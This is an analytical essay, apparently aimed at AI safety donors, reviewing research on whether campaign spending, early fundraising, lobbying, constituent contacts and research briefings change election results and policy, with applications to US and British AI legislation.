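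This matters for primaries, where bringing out more Democrats than Republicans doesn't help a candidate. Sides and colleagues are more convincing, because the effect is larger for more obscure offices, while a change in turnout should help a party's candidates for every office about equally. If they are right, adverts should work well in a primary between unknown candidates. But they left primary adverts out of their data, so this is a guess based on general elections.

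In House races, a big-city television market also covers many districts, so a candidate there pays to reach millions of people who cannot vote in the race. The large effect in the table therefore does not mean that votes are cheap. Super PACs often pay more than candidates, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election. Some AI safety donors have assumed that a vote in a congressional primary costs $100 to $300, which is similar to the prices in the table, but no experiment has confirmed it.

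Races for attorney general look cheaper. If adverts in these races cost as much and reach as many voters as adverts for governor, a vote would cost about $125 × 0.055 ÷ 0.192, or $36. This is relevant to donors who care about AI because state attorneys general can enforce state AI laws.

### Early money in primaries

Money may do more in the first months of a primary than later through adverts. Candidates need it to hire staff, and other people treat it as evidence of who can win. The Niskanen Center's *How the Money Chase Governs Our Elections* describes the first fundraising report as a signal to rivals, donors and journalists. A strong report may keep a competitor out of the race and bring in money from donors who do not want to back a loser.

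Bonica's *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (2016) found that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins contested primaries, and that candidates who fall behind early are more likely to drop out. *Early Money Pushes Experienced Candidates Out of House Races* reports that Danielle Thomsen found a similar pattern among experienced politicians in data on about 26,000 House candidates from 1980 to 2022.

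These studies do not show that the money caused the result. Bonica acknowledges that donors may seek out the candidates most likely to win. For example, a popular state senator might raise $300,000 in a month by calling people who have known her for years. Many of them would also endorse her, knock on doors and persuade their neighbours. A newcomer who got the same $300,000 from strangers would have the money but little of that help. In a 2022 Oregon primary, outside groups spent about seven times as much supporting one candidate as they spent supporting the winner, and that candidate lost by roughly two to one.

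*No Experience Required* found that from 2016 to 2020, political newcomers were more likely to win their primaries if they had raised more early money from outside their districts. In earlier elections, early money from inside the district had been the best predictor. This is some evidence that donors can help candidates in other districts, but national donors also notice talented candidates, so reverse causation is a problem here too.

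Donors could settle whether campaign money changes who wins by agreeing on a list of promising candidates and choosing at random which ones to support early. They would need many candidates, since each primary produces only one winner.

Because of the limit on gifts to candidates, $350,000 in early money has to come from at least 100 people. A super PAC can spend that amount on its own, but the money does not appear as receipts in the candidate's first report. If early money works mainly as a signal of support, a hundred donors who each give the maximum could help the candidate more than one donor who gives the same total to a super PAC.

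### Where an extra dollar is most likely to matter

Extra spending changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer votes than the money buys. At $200 a vote, $100,000 buys 500 votes. Suppose a hypothetical primary has 60,000 voters, and any result from a 20-point loss to a 20-point win is equally likely. The candidate would then have about a 2 per cent chance of losing by fewer than 500 votes. In a general election with 350,000 voters and the same spread of possible results, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent.

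Money should therefore have the most effect in small electorates, when the result is hard to predict, few others are spending, and voters know little about the candidates and cannot choose by party. Primaries in safe seats where no incumbent is running meet most of these conditions, since turnout is usually low and the candidates are often obscure. The winner of such a primary is also almost certain to take the seat and may hold it for decades.

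They fit less well once national groups take an interest. If several super PACs have already spent millions, voters have probably heard of the leading candidates and will learn little from another advert. Donors may also struggle to tell which of six or seven candidates is close to winning, especially in the early months, when a contribution might help most.

The larger drawback is that the candidates in such a primary usually agree on a lot. In a safe Democratic seat, the money replaces one Democrat with another, and both might have voted for the same AI bills. Candidates in a close general election differ more on most issues, but votes there are harder to win. AI does not yet divide the parties neatly, so candidates could differ more on AI within a primary than between the parties. Donors would have to check this race by race.

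## Studies of whether the winner changes policy

Helping a candidate win is worth the money only if the candidate would govern differently from whoever would otherwise have held the seat. House Democrats vote further to the left than House Republicans, but part of that gap comes from the places they represent, since Democrats win more often in Massachusetts than in Alabama. The gap therefore doesn't measure how differently a Democrat and a Republican would vote in the same seat.

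### How a close-election study works

Researchers get round the problem by looking only at races that either candidate could have won. A typical study of the US House goes like this:

1. Collect the elections in which the Democrat won between 48 and 52 per cent of the two-party vote.
2. Divide them at 50 per cent, into districts that a Democrat barely won and districts that a Democrat barely lost.
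3. Check that the two sets of districts looked alike before the election, for example in income, region and how their previous representatives voted.
4. Compare what happened afterwards. The difference is the effect of electing the Democrat.

The method works because neither candidate controls the exact result. Rain or a last push by the other side can move a few hundred votes, so the winner of a very close race is largely random.

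US House elections seem to break this rule. Between 1946 and 2010, Democrats won 59 House races by less than half a percentage point, and their party already held the seat in almost 60 per cent of them. They lost 54 races by that little, and their party had held the seat in only 25 per cent of those. If these races were coin tosses, the two figures should be about the same. Eggers, Fowler and colleagues (2015), in *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, looked for the same pattern in more than 40,000 close races, including American state and mayoral elections and elections in nine other countries. They found it nowhere else and think the House pattern may be due to chance.

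Strictly, the results apply only to places with close elections. They can't show how a senator who won by 30 points will behave, or what happens when a party wins by a landslide.

Marshall (2024) explains in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* that it is also hard to isolate the effect of one candidate trait. Suppose voters like candidates who promise to regulate AI. A candidate who makes that promise and still only just wins must be less appealing in some other way, perhaps because of unpopular views on tax. Comparing such winners with their narrowly defeated counterparts would mix the effect of caring about AI with the effects of these other traits. This is a smaller problem for donors, because any candidate they help elect brings those other traits into office too. The bigger problem for them is that very few candidates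 have made AI risk a priority, so there are not yet enough close races to study.

### Whether politicians change when they feel safer

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, studied 915 close House races from 1946 to 1995 to find out whether elections change policy by determining who holds office or by giving politicians incentives. They used scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, to measure how members voted. The group picks about 20 prominent votes in each Congress and rates every member from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more liberal voting.

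The study compares consecutive elections. A party that barely wins a seat in 1992 enters the 1994 election as the incumbent party, which gives its candidate a large advantage. If fear of losing pulls politicians towards the centre, a Democrat who wins in 1994 should vote further to the left where the party already held the seat than where it did not. But if politicians follow their own views, the 1992 result can affect how the seat's representative votes after 1994 only by changing which party wins.

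The calculation is short:

- A narrow Democratic win raised the score of the district's representative by 47.6 points in the following term.
- It also raised the chance that a Democrat would win the next election by 48 percentage points.
- If politicians follow only their own views, the representative's score after that next election should be higher by 47.6 × 0.48, or about 22.8 points.
- The actual difference was 21.2 points.

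Selection therefore accounts for the whole difference, although the estimates are imprecise and could have missed an incentive effect of three to five points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern using other interest groups' ratings and a measure based on nearly all House votes. In *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, Button (2018) extended the data to 2012, used newer statistical methods, and got the same result.

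This result counts against Downs's theory and supports the strategy of donors who want to elect better people. It is weaker evidence that threats don't work, because incumbency makes a politician safer in general, while a super PAC threatens to punish a vote on one subject. A member could give in on AI, which few voters follow closely, without changing any of the 20 prominent votes in the score. The study also covers only general elections, and Lee and colleagues suggest that primaries may have more influence on nominees' positions.

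The 48-point advantage also means that a narrow win affects later elections. If the advantage shrinks by the same proportion at every election, winning a House seat once is worth about 1.9 terms (1 + 0.48 + 0.23 + ...). A donor who counts only the first two-year term would undervalue the win by almost half.

### From votes to laws

A large difference in how politicians vote may produce only a small difference in the law. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) scored how liberal each American state's policies were in every year from 1936 to 2014, using nearly 150 policies on subjects such as welfare, abortion, labour and criminal justice. It then compared states where Democrats barely won the governorship, or a majority in the lower house, with states where they barely lost. A state one unit higher on this scale has the liberal version of about 14 per cent more of the policies,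 and the percentage points in the table come from this conversion.

| Democrats narrowly win | Effect after a year, whole period | Effect after a year, recent decades |
|---|---|---|
| Governorship | 0.03 units (0.4 points) | 0.06 units (0.8 points) |
| Majority in the state house | 0.05 units (0.7 points) | 0.08 units (1.1 points) |

The effect of winning a state house disappeared by the fourth year, perhaps because voters turned against the new majority. Caughey and colleagues also followed each state over time, which let them include years without close elections. They found that a large majority changed policy little more than a bare one did. They also found no clear evidence that holding the governorship and both chambers together had a larger effect than the sum of the three offices' separate effects. This fits poorly with veto theories, in which winning the last of the three offices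 should matter most.

They call these effects "incremental". Switching a whole state government from one party to the other moved policy in a year by about a tenth of the typical difference between two states. Measured against the normal spread in each case, the gap in voting between politicians from opposing parties who hold the same office is nearly a hundred times the effect on policy.

Averages can hide big changes, though. Ohio's Democrats took full control of their state in 1948 and passed no major liberal policy in the next two years. North Carolina's Republicans took full control of theirs in 2012 and quickly cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened abortion rules. *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers* (2018) reports that differences between states across 16 areas of policy have grown since the 1970s.

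For a donor who wants one particular law, the value of these small effects depends on which policies change. Caughey and colleagues' data for 2010 cover 45 policies that a state either had or did not have, so adopting one more raises the share a state has by 2.2 percentage points. An effect of 0.8 points is therefore roughly one extra policy for every three governorships narrowly won. That would be a good return if the extra policy were a strong AI law, but the new governor may care more about another issue, such as Medicaid.

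Party control matters most where the parties disagree. Caughey and colleagues estimate that party control had almost no effect in states where the typical Democratic and Republican legislators held nearly the same views. The parties have held similar views on AI so far, though there are signs that this is changing. California, New York and Illinois, all run by Democrats, have passed laws on frontier AI, but we can't tell from three large states whether party was the reason.

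Even a new law may not change social or economic conditions much. Dynes and Holbein (2020), in *Noisy Retrospection*, found no clear and consistent effect of party control on outcomes such as crime, schools and the economy in the two to four years before the next election.

### How much one member can pass

Most donations to candidates help one person rather than a whole majority. Scholars Strategy Network's *Who Are the Most Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* describes the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman use to measure what each member of Congress achieves. They track how far each bill a member sponsors gets, from introduction through committee and floor votes to becoming law. Bills that make major policy changes count for more, and bills that only name post offices count for less. The score is the member's share of everything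 Congress accomplished over two years.

Congress passes few laws per member. UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports that only a handful of bills became law in 2023. In 2024, more than 200 became law as separate bills, or about one for every two or three of the 535 members, and some of those were minor. A typical new member will therefore probably pass no AI law in the first term.

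In the House, committee chairs score higher than other members, the majority party higher than the minority, and senior members higher than new ones. Some of this may reflect skill, since able legislators are more likely to become chairs. LegBranch's *If we want to improve lawmaking* describes a way to check this, called Chair Boost, which measures how much a member's score rises when they become a committee chair. Volden and Wiseman (2018) argue that posts and majority status may matter less in the Senate, because any senator has ways to advance or delay a bill. In *When Process Becomes Power*, Howard and Provins (2026) argue that the rules of a state legislative chamber also shape what both the majority and the minority can get done.

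However, Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, list some first-term members who did much better than their position would predict. The scores don't account for what is in a bill, as Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership* points out, so a legislator who scores well might be effective at passing preemption. A count of sponsored bills also leaves out some of what a champion might do, such as stopping a bad bill or getting a clause on AI testing into someone else's defence bill.

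Lori Trahan's position shows how much a legislator's influence depends on the rest of the chamber. She and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the June preemption draft together, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026, when her party was in the minority. In January she moves into the majority, which should help her more than one new ally would. AI donors can take little credit for her party's new majority. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide how people voted, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The 2026 election could still turn out to be very important for AI policy.

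### What the new Congress can do about AI

How much Democrats can do from January depends on who else has to agree.

| Action | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | Usually a committee's chair or majority, in either chamber |
| Blocking a preemption bill | A majority in either chamber, or 41 senators in most cases |
| Refusing to fund something | Either chamber, at the risk of a government shutdown |
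| Funding something new | Both chambers and the president |
| Mandatory testing, approval of models, or liability for developers | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |

Investigations will probably come first. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect Democrats to investigate the White House's relationship with AI companies and how the companies responded to recent hacking incidents. A committee can force companies to hand over documents, but it can't order them to change how they train a model. Its findings may help pass a law later, and companies sometimes change their behaviour before an embarrassing hearing.

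The Democratic majority will make preemption easier to block, but Congress had already blocked it under the Republicans. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defence bill. The majority would add more protection if the Senate vote had been close. It also can't stop the Justice Department from suing states over their AI laws, as Trump has told the department to do.

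Democrats can bargain over spending bills because Trump needs Congress to fund the government. They could insist on more money for the federal office that tests AI models, or on a ban on using federal money for lawsuits against states. But Trump can refuse to sign, and every demand about AI competes with demands about health care and immigration.

New rules for developers are harder to pass. The morning after the election, Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. If they reach those numbers and all vote together, they would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

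Hashim still expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. Republicans may be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and AI companies may soften their opposition because they expect a Democrat to win the presidency in 2028. Trump might then sign something he would have rejected a year earlier. The vote count makes it plausible that Congress would pass such a law, but the prediction that Trump would sign it is a guess, and he has so far preferred voluntary agreements. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, also describes a federal standard as possible, but predicts that differences between state laws will survive.

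Democrats may not all vote together, either. Irwin and colleagues describe several camps:

- Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders want moratoriums, protection for workers and new taxes.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions, such as slowing advanced AI development instead of banning it, or making data centres pay benefits to the communities around them.
- Others would start with what most people already accept, such as turning California's and New York's disclosure rules into federal law.
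- A group close to the AI safety lobby wants independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports.

Many of the new members fit none of these, and Irwin and colleagues expect some of them to follow the lead of lobbyists. A Democratic insider told the researchers that various factions are simply fighting one another "in the dark."

With 261 seats, House leaders could lose 43 Democratic votes and still pass a bill. In the Senate, leaders need another Republican vote for every Democrat who drops out, so the split matters most there. It favours modest bills unless someone can get the camps to agree.

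Trahan is trying to do that with a tougher FRONTIER Act. Her new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. She writes that strong safety and transparency rules, which once seemed the most she could hope for in a Republican Congress, are now the minimum. The election changed what she proposes by changing what she thinks can pass, even though her seat did not change hands. A study that compared only winners and losers would not detect this effect.

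In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people to prepare for the period just after the midterms and to get something passed before the next primaries. That leaves perhaps a year, during which donors can do little with election money except threaten to spend it. Lobbyists can still try to win over undecided members in that time, and researchers can work out what an evaluator inside an AI company should check.

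### Labour's pledge in Britain

The British Labour Party faced far fewer obstacles. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In July 2024 the party won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. No president could veto its bills, and by convention the House of Lords does not reject a bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

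Two weeks later, in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, Labour said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list an AI bill. By the end of 2025, almost eighteen months after the election, it had not introduced one.

The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Labour acted on that much sooner. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. The ban had few organised opponents and cost the AI industry little. Rules for frontier developers were more awkward, because the government was courting investment from American AI companies and wanted good relations with Trump, who opposed strict regulation. Ministers also began to talk of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which gave them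 a harder problem to solve first.

We cannot be sure which of these reasons mattered most. But a donor who had paid to get the pledge into the manifesto, and then to help Labour win, would have succeeded at both and still had no binding rules at the end of 2025. Labour had enough votes in Parliament to pass them from its first day in government. The pledge lacked a minister willing to use political capital on it, and people outside government who could make further delay politically damaging.

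## Trials and statistical studies of lobbying and research advice

The effect of outside pressure on officeholders is hard to measure because groups mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them and might have voted the same way anyway. In a few trials, researchers have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which officials a group contacts. These trials are much rarer than experiments on voters, and most took place in state legislatures.

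### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action wanted members of the US House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It e-mailed the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports that CREDO told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and told the other 127 only that they were constituents.

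| Who the office made available | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing a delegation as "donors" rather than constituents barely changed its chance of getting a meeting, but more than tripled its chance of seeing someone senior. Of the 64 offices contacted about donors, 12 offered a senior official, compared with 7 of the 127 contacted about constituents. Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but its true size is uncertain because so few offices offered a senior official.

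CREDO's e-mail did not mention how much the visitors had given, or to whom. Some offices may have hoped for a donation later, while others may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group was serious. Either way, people who give to a few candidates may get a better hearing from many other politicians. Studies that compare politicians who received a donor's money with those who did not would miss this benefit, so the weak link between contributions and votes in earlier research may understate the effect of donations.

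It is less clear that the better meetings achieved anything. Only nine of the 191 representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the proportion was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

Living in the district matters too. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee 2020) describes two earlier experiments in which congressional staff filled in a mock diary for their boss. They favoured constituents, but gave no significant advantage to people from political action committees. Staff may favour these committees less in an exercise than in real life. But the findings are compatible with those from CREDO's visits, because all of CREDO's visitors were local. An AI safety group that wants to see a chief of staff should probably send local people who also give to campaigns.

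### Calls and e-mails from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has run two trials of whether legislators vote differently after hearing from constituents. In the first, published in 2009, Bergan randomly divided 120 New Hampshire legislators into two groups, and a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces asked its supporters to e-mail only one of them. According to Porter Magee, the e-mails had a significant effect on two pivotal votes. The forum post *Writing Your Representatives* puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of three e-mails per legislator, each of whom represents only about 3,000 people.

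The estimate is probably too high. If Bergan split the legislators into equal groups and the vote was close, a difference of less than about 18 points would not have been statistically significant. A trial of that size can therefore detect an effect only if the effect is very large or chance exaggerates it.

According to the study reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan thought phone calls might work even better than e-mails, since legislators tell pollsters that they take calls more seriously. Bergan and Richard Cole tested this in 2011 with a Michigan health group that wanted a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called voters, described the bill and offered to connect them directly to their legislator. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65.

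*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that state legislators who were due to get calls from constituents were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill. Sixty-five calls to a legislator worked no better than 22, perhaps because state legislators so rarely hear from voters about a minor bill that even a few calls stand out. If the effect held for every legislator, about 3,300 calls would have gained the bill roughly 18 votes across the two chambers, which is a small effort for the result, at least when the vote is close.

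Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are better known or divide the parties. Competition for legislators' attention is also far greater in Washington. In 2013 a member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. Much of this is bulk e-mail. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that ten thousand e-mails now cost a group about as much to produce as a hundred, so staff can learn little from a full inbox about how much voters care. Twenty calls about AI might impress a state legislator who has never had one, but few members of Congress would notice them.

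Legislators can also use polls to learn what their voters want. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending plans and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. A group that tries this to support an AI bill risks losing the votes of legislators whose districts dislike the bill.

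### Lobbyists who changed nothing

Direct lobbying has done worse in trials. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In a Southern state, a disabled veteran and former intern in the legislature met 22 legislators in their offices and explained bills to help veterans. Legislators were no more likely to cosponsor the bills he had explained to them.

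In a Northern state, a private college's lobbyist e-mailed legislators a page of research on student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support. A year later he did this again and also sent copies by post. Legislators who received the research in both years tweeted in support 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for those who never received it. Then the president of a colleges' association e-mailed legislators about student aid, and none of them tweeted, whether or not they had received the message.

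The Northern results are weak evidence about lobbying in general. A legislator can argue for a college grant in a budget meeting without tweeting about it. All three lobbyists also started after the bills' contents were largely settled. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or deciding whether it gets a hearing. That would fit the theory that lobbying mostly helps allies do their work.

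The Southern trial is more informative because legislators also heard the same information from someone else. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus briefed a different random group, and support for the bills rose by about 4 points. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates. But the trial compared only two people, and one may have been better at explaining bills. The staff member also seems to have been Zelizer, a co-author of the study, who describes giving such briefings in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

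Two other trials that Camp and colleagues discuss suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. In one, a call from an interest group's employee did not win over state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for an education budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took them out to dinner, but the same lobbying in the capitol building had no effect.

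Bergan's callers might have succeeded where these lobbyists failed for at least two reasons. Callers gave legislators information about their own voters, which is hard to dismiss, while a lobbyist's research might leave out whatever hurts the lobbyist's case. The trials also measured different things. Bergan looked at votes that legislators had to cast anyway, so a slight push could tip someone with no strong view. Cosponsoring a bill or tweeting about it takes extra effort, and most legislators never do it.

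### Briefings for legislators and mayors

A year earlier, in the same Southern legislature, Zelizer had offered 76 legislators a private staff briefing on four bills each, picked at random from 16 that would help veterans (*Legislating while Learning*, 2018). The briefings covered the problem, the cost and the change in the law. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between bills and legislators, the gain was 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 8.4.

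One of the bills had a serious drafting error, and legislators who heard about it in detail were 17 points less likely to vote for it, even after its sponsor had corrected the mistake. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, but it suggests that the briefings did more than remind legislators that a bill existed. A group that pays for honest research should expect some bills to lose votes because of it.

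The information most influenced legislators on bills they were already inclined to support. Its effect may also spread, since Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, found that legislators take cues from one another. But cosponsoring a bill does not ensure that it becomes law. Only six of the 16 bills reached the House floor, and most of the others failed because of their cost, which a better briefing could not change.

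Mayors in Brazil can more easily act on what they learn. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with them, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*. In the first, mayors and other local officials could give up some of their chances in a prize draw to see the results of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, they were willing to give up chances worth about $36, and more for a large study than a small one. Most then changed their estimate of how well such a programme would work, but about a quarter did not.

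The second experiment tested whether research changes policy:

1. At a convention for newly elected mayors in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on how to raise more tax.
2. A presenter explained trials showing that people are more likely to pay their taxes if they get a reminder letter. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.
3. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited asked each town whether it used reminders.
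4. About 32 per cent of the uninvited mayors' towns did. Going to the session raised the chance by 10.3 points.

An invitation therefore raised adoption by about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3), so about every 25 invitations led one more town to send reminders. The result is promising but far from certain, because the 10.3 points have a standard error of 5.3, which gives a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to about 21. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that mayors would have done the same if someone they trusted had recommended the letters without any evidence.

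Reminder letters cost little, raise money and have no organised opponents. A mayor can introduce them without a legislature's approval. Mandatory testing of frontier models has none of these advantages. The closest match in AI policy is probably a decision an agency head can make alone, such as which test to use to measure a model's hacking ability.

### Why cities ignore their own results

Officials don't always use research, even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) looked at 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Most trials tested small changes to how a city writes to people, such as a clearer letter. DellaVigna and colleagues later followed up with the 67 city departments involved and found that the cities had adopted the tested changes from only 27 per cent of the trials.

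How well a change had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 per cent of the changes that seemed to make things worse. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. New wording in an existing message tended to stay in the template and go out again the next year, whereas someone had to decide to send a new message again, and often nobody did. Cost doesn't explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing to send. Both researchers and practitioners had expected cities to pay more attention to the evidence.

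The quality of evidence may therefore matter less than whether an official has to do anything new to use it. A researcher with a better test for dangerous abilities in AI models could offer it as a revision to a procedure that an agency already runs every few months. The agency might then keep using the test by default, whereas a separate report would need someone inside the agency to push for it.

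These cities had at least agreed to run the trials. No study here tested research that a rich industry was trying to discredit.

### The advantage of defending the status quo

Trials can test the effect of an e-mail or a meeting, but not of a campaign that lasts for years with lobbyists on both sides. To study those, researchers have to compare real campaigns, and they can only partly correct for the differences between them. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. They chose the issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they were working on, so the study included obscure issues as well as famous ones. On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

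Defenders of existing policy have a large advantage because they need to block a bill at only one stage. Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages: a committee, both chambers and the president. Its chance of becoming law is then 24 per cent. Complete control of one stage would let a supporter raise this to 34 per cent, but would let an opponent reduce it to zero. Defenders also win whenever Congress is too busy to act.

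Neither lobbying budgets nor PAC spending predicted which side would win. Baumgartner and colleagues doubted that this meant money was useless, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. Spending by opposing groups may cancel out, and rich groups often share a side with poor ones. Existing policy also reflects earlier victories, so an industry that has spent heavily to keep a tax break it won decades ago would appear in the data as spending a lot without changing policy.

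Money did seem to matter in the case of the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, used share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with its lobbying spending. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose was more effective per dollar than lobbying by companies that expected to gain. Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points.

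People who want new federal rules on frontier AI are in the weaker position, as supporters of the climate bill were, but they are in the stronger position when they defend state laws against preemption. If winning either fight mattered equally, an extra dollar would usually do more if spent opposing preemption.

### Why a tiny effect can be worth paying for

Meng and Rode estimate that the 13-point drop caused $60 billion in expected climate damage, so they valued the whole bill at about $460 billion ($60 billion ÷ 0.13). At that value, even a change of a tenth of a point would have been worth $460 million to the world.

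Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied lobbying for and against the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, yet Kang estimates that it earned companies an average return of more than 130 per cent. The estimate comes from a model in which companies choose their spending strategically, so it isn't independent proof that the spending was worthwhile.

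Lobbying can be worth the money even when its effect is too small for any trial to detect. Suppose a bill would cost a company $1 billion, and $500,000 of lobbying reduces the bill's chance of passing from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. The company saves $1 million on average, twice what it spent. To distinguish 4.9 from 5 per cent reliably, researchers would need about 760,000 bills with the lobbying and as many without it.

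The same problem affects studies of donations. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies whose favoured candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, and followed share prices as the odds changed in Senate races. It found no evidence that companies gained value when candidates they had supported won. This counts against the idea that donations routinely buy enormous favours. But if a company worth $10 billion gave a candidate $5,000 and got a favour worth $1 million, its value would rise by only 0.01 per cent, too little to detect among daily share price movements. The result also concerns benefits to particular companies, while AI safety donors want laws that apply to everyone.

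*Writing Your Representatives* applies this kind of reasoning to letters to Congress. It combines a smaller effect per message than Bergan found with records of how close past votes were. The median estimate is that changing one outcome in Congress takes 2.2 million messages. A campaign that sends 19,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of changing one. This is a rough guess because it relies on two trials in state legislatures and an assumption about how much harder it is to get attention in Washington.

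Donors should be wary of this argument, even though the arithmetic is right. It can be used to justify almost any spending on AI risk if the donor thinks the stakes are high enough. When an effect is too small to measure, nobody can tell whether it is 0.1 points, zero or slightly negative, and a campaign that annoys an undecided senator would do harm. The stakes are also equally high for electoral politics, lobbying and research, so they are no reason to choose one over the others.

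### When lobbying and research depend on elections

In trials, lobbying and research have worked best on policies that few people opposed and on which the parties had not taken firm positions, such as anti-bullying policies and reminder letters. AI was once like this, but both sides now spend heavily on elections, and members of Congress hear from paid lobbyists on every major bill. Persuasion on the main question, whether to regulate frontier AI, will probably be harder than the trials suggest.

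Many details of an AI law will still get little public attention, such as what counts as a safety incident or which records an outside evaluator may see. Lobbyists and researchers should have more influence over these details, provided that Congress is already writing a law. They should also have more influence over the many small decisions that agencies make when they enforce one.

Both routes also need someone in office who is willing to listen. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, and did not recover. The drop was larger if the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. Clients were evidently paying for access to a particular person as well as for expertise.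 The study doesn't show that they got better policy in return, since clients can overpay for access.

When the Senate changes hands in January 2027, lobbyists with friends among the new committee chairs will become more valuable, and those who know only the outgoing chairs will lose much of their influence. AI safety groups that spent years getting to know members of both parties are partly protected from this, unlike a group that hired one well-connected former aide. A research group may keep more of its value, because a good test for dangerous models is useful regardless of who introduced it. However, Zelizer's results suggest that its work will mainly influence legislators who are already sympathetic.

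In New Hampshire, where Bergan ran his first trial, an election helped a cause that had nearly succeeded by persuasion. The state Senate defeated a smoke-free bill by 12 votes to 11. In the next election, an anti-tobacco group sent voters leaflets on the candidates' positions, and supporters of the bill replaced three senators who had opposed it, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law is…*. The new Senate passed a smoke-free bill by 17 to 7.

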